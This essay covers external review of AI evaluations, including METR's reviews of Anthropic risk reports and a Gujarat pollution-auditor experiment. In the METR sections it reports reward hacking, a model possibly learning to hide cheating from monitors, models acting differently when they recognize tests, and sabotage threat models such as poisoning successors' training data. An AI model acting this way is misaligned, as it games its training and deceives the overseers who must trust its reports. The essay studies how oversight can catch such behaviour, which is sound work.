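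The three zombie trials that Carlisle identified without seeing spreadsheets of patient data had unusually visible faults. One manuscript reported 32 rates, such as 26 patients out of 100, and the numerator was even every time. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, the probability of this would be about one in four billion. Another manuscript gave 23 p-values, 21 of which were wrong. The third contained data and graphs copied from a published paper.

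Carlisle also applied a statistical test to the published averages. Randomly allocated groups of patients should be neither suspiciously different nor suspiciously alike at the start of a trial, and the test measures how unusual the reported groups are. Only 12 of the 73 trials with false data had results below the 1% threshold that one leading journal uses to trigger an investigation. A reviewer who requested spreadsheets only for those 12 trials would have missed the other 61.

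The gap between 44% and 2% overstates what access to the data achieves, because Carlisle did not choose the 153 trials at random. Until March 2019, Carlisle requested data mainly when a trial already looked suspicious, and did so for only 16 of 314 trials. The journal then began routinely asking for data from seven countries that submitted many trials, including China and Egypt, and Carlisle examined spreadsheets for 137 of the next 212 trials. In an editorial published with the study, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2020) calls the 153 trials "a biased, select sample".

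Comparing the two periods gives a fairer estimate, because each period includes every trial, whether or not Carlisle had its data. Carlisle found false data in 4% of trials (12 of 314) in the earlier period and 29% (61 of 212) in the later one. The later rate is about 7.5 times the earlier one, whereas the original comparison gave a ratio of 27. The periods may have differed in other ways, such as the mix of submissions or Carlisle's experience. But if 29% of the earlier trials also had false data, Carlisle found roughly one in eight of about 90 such trials.

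Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the later trials. All 35 that were bad enough to retract had spreadsheets available. These 35 tended to have fewer authors and all took place at a single hospital or centre, but no such feature reliably separated them from the rest. The study used the findings of the original investigations, so it does not test whether Carlisle judged the trials correctly.

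Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the data. Carlisle found some false data only on a second or third look. Ioannidis argues that Carlisle caught the crude cases, such as blocks of cells pasted from one part of a spreadsheet to another, and that more skilful fabricators would have escaped detection. Nobody measured whether a second expert would have classified the same trials in the same way.

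Requesting data can expose errors before anyone reads the data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes 68 later trials whose authors were asked by the journal for patient data and statistical code. In six of these trials (9%), the authors then reported errors in their own manuscripts. Similarly, Anthropic staff found the overlooked transcripts while gathering material for METR.

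The research teams for 59 of the 68 trials supplied their patient data, although few had offered it in their manuscripts. Bramley suggests that they had a stronger reason to cooperate with a journal deciding whether to publish their work than they would have had with other researchers later. An outside reader of an AI company's report usually has nothing like publication to offer or withhold.

### Wording the finding

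A reviewer who has only the published figures can find faulty arithmetic, impossible values, inconsistent tables and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. But a faulty grader or a contaminated test usually produces consistent figures. The hypothetical grader described earlier gave a score of 59.0% instead of 70%, and that score passes every check in this section. Careful fabrication also passes, because averages calculated from invented individual results will match those results.

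A finding should therefore describe the numbers, not the people who produced them. Levayer and colleagues found no evidence of systemic fraud in trials published in spine journals and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. In response, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that published data can reveal errors or improbable patterns, but that only an investigation can establish their cause. It advises against concluding either that fraud occurred or that it did not. By the same reasoning, a reviewer can say that a score of 80.9% did not come from one run over 500 tasks, but cannot say that the company inflated it.

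When the missing information has known limits, the reviewer can report a range. Suppose a model passed 116 of 200 tasks, and the report lists ten of the failures as attempts that were cut short. Without the interruptions, between zero and ten of those attempts would have passed, so the score would have been between 58% and 63% if the other results stayed the same. Allowing for grading errors usually requires stronger assumptions. The earlier range of 55% to 84%, for example, depended on limits for the grader's error rates, and a reviewer should state such limits next to the range.

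If a result depends on a fact that the reviewer can't check, the reviewer should make the finding conditional on that fact. In July, a reader of Anthropic's report could have written that the company had found every incident of this kind if the 141,006 runs included all the tests connected to the internet and the search had missed nothing. The first condition turned out to be false, but the statement would still have been correct, and other readers could have used it to see what to ask about.

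A reviewer should say when the available material can't answer a question. For example, a reviewer who has only a benchmark score can't tell whether the model had memorized the answers. The review should then say "I could not assess contamination" rather than "I found no evidence of contamination," which is also true but implies that the reviewer looked for it. METR faces the same choice of words when it reviews a company's risk report from the document alone.

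A company can help reviewers reach firmer conclusions without releasing its questions or transcripts. If it published the number of tasks, runs and passes behind each score, reviewers could check the arithmetic. Listing the passes and failures for each numbered task would also let them recalculate the margin of error and look for suspect tasks.

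## Outside reviews of company risk reports

A company can show confidential evidence to an outside reviewer, who then tells the public how well the evidence supports the company's claims. Anthropic has done this with METR for several risk reports. A risk report is a company's published argument about how dangerous its models are. It draws on staff surveys, facts about training and experience with earlier models as well as evaluations, so a reviewer can't correct its conclusion by regrading evaluation answers.

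METR occasionally found that a reported fact was wrong. More often it accepted the facts but doubted that they supported Anthropic's conclusions. In several reviews it also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for reasons other than those in the report.

| Review | What METR saw beyond the public report | Time | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff | 10 weeks | Risk is low |
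| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | About 4 weeks | Risk is very low but not negligible; several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, an internal review, other written evidence | 9 weeks | Risk is very low, but the report does not establish this |
| October 20, 2026: misalignment | The internal version of the report | "Relatively lightweight" | Risk is probably low, but the report can't confidently rule out misalignment |
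| November 5, 2026: automated research | Private version of the report, extensive internal data, about 15 staff interviews | 11 weeks | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

### The pilot review

Anthropic argued in its pilot report that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means autonomous actions by a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successors' training data. Anthropic based this conclusion on three general claims about Opus 4, namely that it was unreliable at complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

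METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm or deny. One was that training had not penalized the model for writing about bad behaviour in its reasoning. A model penalized for this might learn to leave such thoughts out, which would make innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence that the model was harmless. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

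METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview would probably not have revealed a mistake like the one about training, which Anthropic itself found only after a second look. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

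Most of METR's objections were to Anthropic's inferences. One concerned reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score in training. Anthropic had penalized the reward hacks it caught, and this could have taught Opus 4 to hide its cheating better. Anthropic's main evidence against this was that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. The company argued that the mentions should have fallen faster if the model were learning to hide its cheating. METR replied that nobody knows what the two rates should be in such a model.

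Suppose the model cheats 100 times early in training. The company catches 80 cases and finds that the model mentioned 60 of them. Later the model cheats 50 times but hides it better, so the company catches eight cases and finds that the model mentioned six. Both counts have fallen by 90%, although actual cheating has only halved.

METR's earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published review listed three and nine. METR called an issue significant if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the main conclusion. The drop is only a rough measure of what Anthropic fixed, because METR added some issues later and Anthropic also fixed problems that METR raised outside the drafts. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say that working with METR and an internal review team led Anthropic to revise its threat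 models substantially and to change how it trains models, partly to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor. They largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern.

METR received a draft of the internal team's review near the start of its own review of the same report, so the two lists of problems were not independent. Capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between two lists to estimate what both missed, therefore can't reliably estimate how many problems remained.

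### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well the company's alignment assessment could detect misaligned behaviour. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in some tests because it recognized them as tests. METR also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected. The known misses show that the assessment didn't catch all misaligned behaviour, but they can't show what share it missed.

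Anthropic sent METR a revised report on March 3, and METR reviewed both versions. It recommended that readers use its review of the original, dated February 11. That review preserves a record of the original's errors, which would be lost if a company corrected a draft before anyone outside saw it.

The May review covered a different argument, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of the relevant abilities had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

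Five of the 16 participants initially chose an option other than "unlikely", the lowest. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer.

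This was a simple counting error, and correcting it barely affects the strength of the case. The answer options were a bigger problem. "Unlikely" covered every probability below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Even if every employee had answered "unlikely", they could all have thought the odds were nearly even, which is far from "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

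The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic contacted only the five employees whose answers implied more risk. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's capabilities on reflection. Some of the other 11 might also have misread the question, or changed their minds in the other direction, but talking to just the five could only make the model look less capable. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

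METR had other doubts about the survey. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. One table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see", wording that may have nudged people towards low answers. METR's experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work.

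Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields but did not explicitly argue that AI would automate it before fields such as dangerous biological research. METR thought the assumption was probably right but did not investigate it deeply because it lacked the expertise. Anthropic had also considered only full automation. If AI systems ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up dramatically and create the same risks.

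METR therefore judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It expected Anthropic to correct the count and add the word "modest" to the description of the improvements, so it wrote a second version of the review that reflected those changes. They would resolve one of METR's five significant issues and one of its four minor ones. The survey result would then be accurate, but still weak evidence for the conclusion.

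Anthropic had the right to redact the May review or veto it. It did neither, and it let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

### Two reviews of one report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this section using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did not. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

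METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last admission affects how much the agreement should reassure a reader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader initially sees a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that METR always recognizes a low risk as low. If METR would recognize a high risk nine times out of ten, its verdict of "low" reduces the reader's estimate to about 1%. If it would recognize a high risk only half the time, the estimate falls only to about 5%. The same reasoning applies to all five reviews. Every one agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so none shows what METR would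 do if the risk were high.

The November review covered another section of the same report, on automated research. METR had far more material this time, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore examine Anthropic's measurements but could not rerun them on those models.

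In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a preset level meant to signal growing risk from automated research.

Part of the disagreement came from a difference between the public and private versions of the report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true factor could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of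 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

A factor of 1.97 is below two, so the public statement could be literally correct for that indicator. But it was misleading because it expressed more certainty than the private analysis did. The measurements were far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

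METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, gives an idea of the uncertainty by estimating a related quantity, the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving from any cause. Since October 2025, their combined benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

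METR was still unsure about some questions after eleven weeks. It looked for bottlenecks that might slow further progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no significant ones for the next 12 months. But it warned that it might be missing important ones, and said its view of them had "changed several times as we received more detailed information". Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes this passage. In a few cases, Anthropic had also refused to share relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

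### What deeper access added

Access alone does not explain why the November findings were more specific. METR was examining a different subject, faster research, which leaves a record of dates, scores and spending, whereas hidden misalignment may leave no obvious trace. The November team also had more time, and its staff may have had different standards. If METR had spent 28 person-weeks on the misalignment section, it might have found little more than Jurkovic and colleagues did.

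The material METR needed for each finding is a better guide to the value of access. METR learned about the training pressure by asking a follow-up question, about the missing survey answer from private correspondence, and about the factor of 1.97 from the private report. No public report showed any of these. Confidential material also helped the document-only review, where examples in the internal version gave METR a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence would have suggested.

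By contrast, any careful reader could have found many of the weak inferences. Anthropic's public documents gave the size of the survey and the 50% cutoff, and a reader can see without internal data that AI could speed up research without fully automating it. In these reviews, private access mostly helped reviewers find wrong or misleading statements of fact, while careful reading was often enough to find weak arguments. There are exceptions, such as the leading wording of the survey, which METR learned about only because Anthropic shared the questions.

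These factual discoveries also relied on the company's candour. Anthropic told METR that the employee had not answered the question, and reported that its own first statement about training was doubtful. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewer could have kept quiet in both cases. METR acknowledged after the pilot that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. METR tried to verify facts independently through its one employee interview, and the roughly 15 interviews in November gave it more information, but Anthropic still decided which requests to grant.

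Greater access also made the November findings harder for others to check. The May and October 20 reviews came out without redactions. In November, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but not what Anthropic had removed. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis by Anthropic.

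METR could measure the effect of access more directly by recording its verdict on the public report before reading the confidential material, then publishing that verdict with the one it reaches afterward. Its paired reviews in March and May already record how its judgment changed between two versions of a report. Comparing two levels of access this way would keep the subject, date and reviewers the same.

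### Agreement for other reasons

In May, METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR's agreement in March had also depended partly on weeks of public use without major incidents.

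Using months of public experience with the model was a sensible way to judge the risk in March or May, but it doesn't validate the report. Nobody had that experience when deciding whether to release the model. An outside reviewer who had only the original argument about automated research at that point might well have rejected it. By May, the same reviewer could have agreed even if Anthropic hadn't improved the argument.

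An absence of known incidents is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a serious incident can go undetected for months. The fourth incident in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, went unnoticed for seven months. It happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR had said about public use.

The reason METR gave in October 2026, that the models' capabilities were limited, has a different weakness. It may not hold for later models. Anthropic would then have to rely more on its evidence about alignment and safeguards, which METR had found far less convincing. A company that remembers only that METR agreed could easily apply the conclusion to a model whose capabilities are no longer limited.

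### Review before the results are final

Reviewers can influence a release decision more if they start before the company has finished its tests. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to comment on its method for testing gpt-oss, a model it planned to let anyone download. Users can retrain such a model, and the developer can't withdraw it once it is released. OpenAI therefore trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve.

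OpenAI reported that the outside reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It replaced an outdated virology test, added a new test free of contamination and tried stronger scaffolds, all of which affected the measurements themselves. In the May review of Opus 4.6, METR could also recommend better survey questions, but Anthropic had already collected the answers, so the advice could only help the next survey.

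A reviewer who approves a method in advance can't see the mistakes the company later makes in carrying it out, such as a broken grader or a miscounted response. If METR had reviewed only the survey questions, it could have improved the answer options but would not have caught the missing sixteenth answer.

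## Who chooses, pays and checks the reviewers

In the reviews of risk reports described above, the company decided who would examine its work and how much they would see. A reviewer who depends on a company for access or income has a reason to go easy on it. It is hard to tell how often reviewers of AI evaluations do this, because nobody has a second, trusted measurement to compare with their reviews. Economists who studied pollution auditors in India had such a measurement, and could also change the auditors' incentives.

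### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors must requalify every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for filing a false report.

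Regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of cases, measuring the same pollutants again, usually within a couple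 of weeks.

In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of that year, the researchers back-checked a sample of plants under the old system too. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, with 73% of the plants at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, but the back-checks found that 56% were. Auditors must therefore have passed at least 65% of the readings that were over the limit.

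Under the new system, the gap between reported and actual compliance fell from 29 percentage points to about five. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported particle levels in smoke just under the limit at 39% of plants, while back-checks found such levels at 14%.

Several auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at a plant in the old one, so better auditors can't explain the change. These firms knew how to measure pollution and reported it more honestly when their incentives changed.

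The plants also responded, cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserves its harshest penalties. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the average drop also depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

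### What the experiment can credit

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show what random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have done alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. A higher flat fee without back-checks would leave auditors free to take a second payment from the plant.

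The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But accuracy pay began for everyone in the new system at the same time, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms reported more accurately at plants in the old system after a back-check on one of their clients.

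In AI evaluation, as in Gujarat's old audit system, the company under review usually picks the reviewer and decides whether to invite them back. But the Gujarat auditors could have reported the right numbers and often chose not to, whereas honest, careful reviewers miss many of the errors in AI evaluations. Paying the mathematicians who first checked FrontierMath from a central fund would not have helped them recognize a wrong answer. The Gujarat experiment is more relevant to questions on which a reviewer can be lenient, such as whether the evidence supports calling a risk "very low".

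Gujarat also had legal limits and a standard way to measure each pollutant, so two honest teams would usually agree on whether a plant had broken the law. AI evaluators have far fewer shared standards. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become more variable as evaluations move from single models to groups of agents. Gujarat had 34 to 42 auditing firms to choose from in each year of the experiment, while few organizations have the skills to evaluate the most advanced AI models.

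### Choosing and paying evaluators

In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reports. The promise is voluntary. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

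Anthropic's first two partners are funded differently. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture directly, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. METR is using its own money and says it accepts none from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic says evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which would be closer to the central fund in Gujarat.

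In an open letter, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed as minimum conditions that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on what an evaluator finds. A fixed fee satisfies the last condition, but an evaluator might still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Randomly assigning auditors in Gujarat removed that worry, because the plants could not influence who audited them the following year.

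Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates. A possible takeover creates a similar problem, because an assessor hoping to be bought by the company it assesses would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

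An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company in other ways. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement about its informal work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, METR disclosed that companies had given it non-public access and computing credits. An evaluator can't test unreleased models without access, and a company can offer that access to someone else.

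David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have a different objection, that METR has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are a reason to check for bias, but they don't show that a particular review was biased. METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company's public report understated how much AI was speeding up research. That is some evidence against bias, but a sympathetic reviewer could publish such criticisms and still be too lenient in the overall verdict. A better test would be to have evaluators without those ties assess the same evidence separately.

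Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat. A draw among OpenAI's four assessors might send specialists in a model's internal activity to review a staff survey. An independent body could instead draw from a separate list of qualified evaluators for each kind of work. But if a list had only two or three names, a company would have a good idea of which evaluator it would get. Companies would also have to give evaluators they had not chosen access to some of their most sensitive systems.

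Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few entities. Members of a small group may also miss the same errors, especially if they trained in the same places and use the same tests.

### How much an evaluator can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. Each combines access to the model with access to information about it. For each level, the table shows the kinds of model access and what the company would disclose about its own evaluations.

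| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the company's own evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning | The company's statements about its test runs, including conflicting results |
| AL2 | Also see the probabilities behind its words and train it further on chosen data | Also methods, sample sizes and margins of error |
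| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal activity | Also full reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it exactly. It mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. By their reading, "best practice" would give an evaluator only AL1, the lowest of the three.

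Deeper access to the model helps evaluators take new measurements. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, an evaluator who can see its probabilities can read that figure directly. Without that access, the evaluator would have to ask the question about 100 times to estimate the chance to within nine percentage points. Training the model further can also bring out a dangerous ability that ordinary questions miss.

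To find errors in the company's original measurements, an evaluator needs the information in the last column. At AL1, the company might only confirm that an evaluator's findings don't contradict its own, as OpenAI once did for METR. If the same faulty test had misled both, the company could truthfully confirm this even though both were wrong. With AL3 records, a reviewer could read the transcripts and check the method. Inspecting a model's internal activity would never reveal that someone had miscounted a staff survey. Charnock and colleagues also conclude that one kind of access can't generally replace another, although deeper access can partly compensate for a short schedule.

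Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry one company's methods to another. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's embedded team because of the risk that evaluators could carry it to other companies, though it generally tries to share it when the stakes justify that. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of every file an evaluator opens. These methods take staff time to set up.

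Evaluators may also have secrets, such as private test questions that a company could train its model on if it saw them in advance. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls it a "mutual privacy problem" when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. One possible solution is to run the test in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, without exposing either side's data. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

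OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which makes its work the closest of the four to a review of original measurements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI will also select the staff whom Apollo can interview. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

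Assessors can use interviews to check the company's written account. If managers choose whom an assessor meets, they can leave out employees who would contradict them, without asking anyone to lie. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

### Whether access produces evidence

Permission to see records doesn't mean that anyone has read them, understood them or used them to test a claim. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

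The amount of material is one obstacle for reviewers. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs responds that banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure, while METR has six people at Anthropic. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with new documents. Krell is outside the project, but the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives this prediction some support.

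That investigation involved so much material that the three researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. The researchers' findings could therefore contain the kinds of error they were looking for in OpenAI's work.

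An evaluator can make this problem visible by reporting how much of the material it examined and how it chose that part. Suppose METR had access to 20,000 transcripts, read 400 chosen at random and found no serious incident. If METR would have recognized any incident it read, a reader could be 95% confident that fewer than about 150 of the 20,000 contained one. If METR reported only that it had access to 20,000 transcripts and found nothing, the result would sound more reassuring, but readers couldn't work out any such limit.

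### Time and records

The EU's code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat a run that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

A longer period may delay a release. The company may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, in which case the evaluators' findings apply to a version the public never uses. A company could address this by giving evaluators an early version to prepare their tests, and then time to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

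For some risks, even a review a month before release is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm while a company is still developing it or using it internally. The Hugging Face incident happened at one of these stages, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is one of the organizations that would do the embedded evaluations, but the example supports its point.

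Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. The agreement limits this first assessment to that run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. The assessment could find new faults in OpenAI's monitoring of the run, but it can't show whether another run had the same faults.

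Evaluators also depend on the transcripts and model versions the company keeps. Charnock and colleagues call for evaluators to have lasting access to the same model version, so that others can repeat their work and the company can't report only its best runs. A company could promise to keep transcripts, graders and model versions for a fixed number of years after publishing a result.

Such a promise would create security risks as well as storage costs. Transcripts of biology tests may contain dangerous instructions, and those of cybersecurity tests may expose weaknesses in real organizations. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting the riskiest records to evaluators with strong security. This would allow later review without making the records public, though fewer people could check the evaluator.

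With saved transcripts, a second reviewer can grade exactly the same attempts as the first, even years later. The Gujarat researchers couldn't do this because a plant's pollution changes from day to day, so a back-check ten days later might differ from the auditor's reading even if the auditor had been honest.

### Random back-checks

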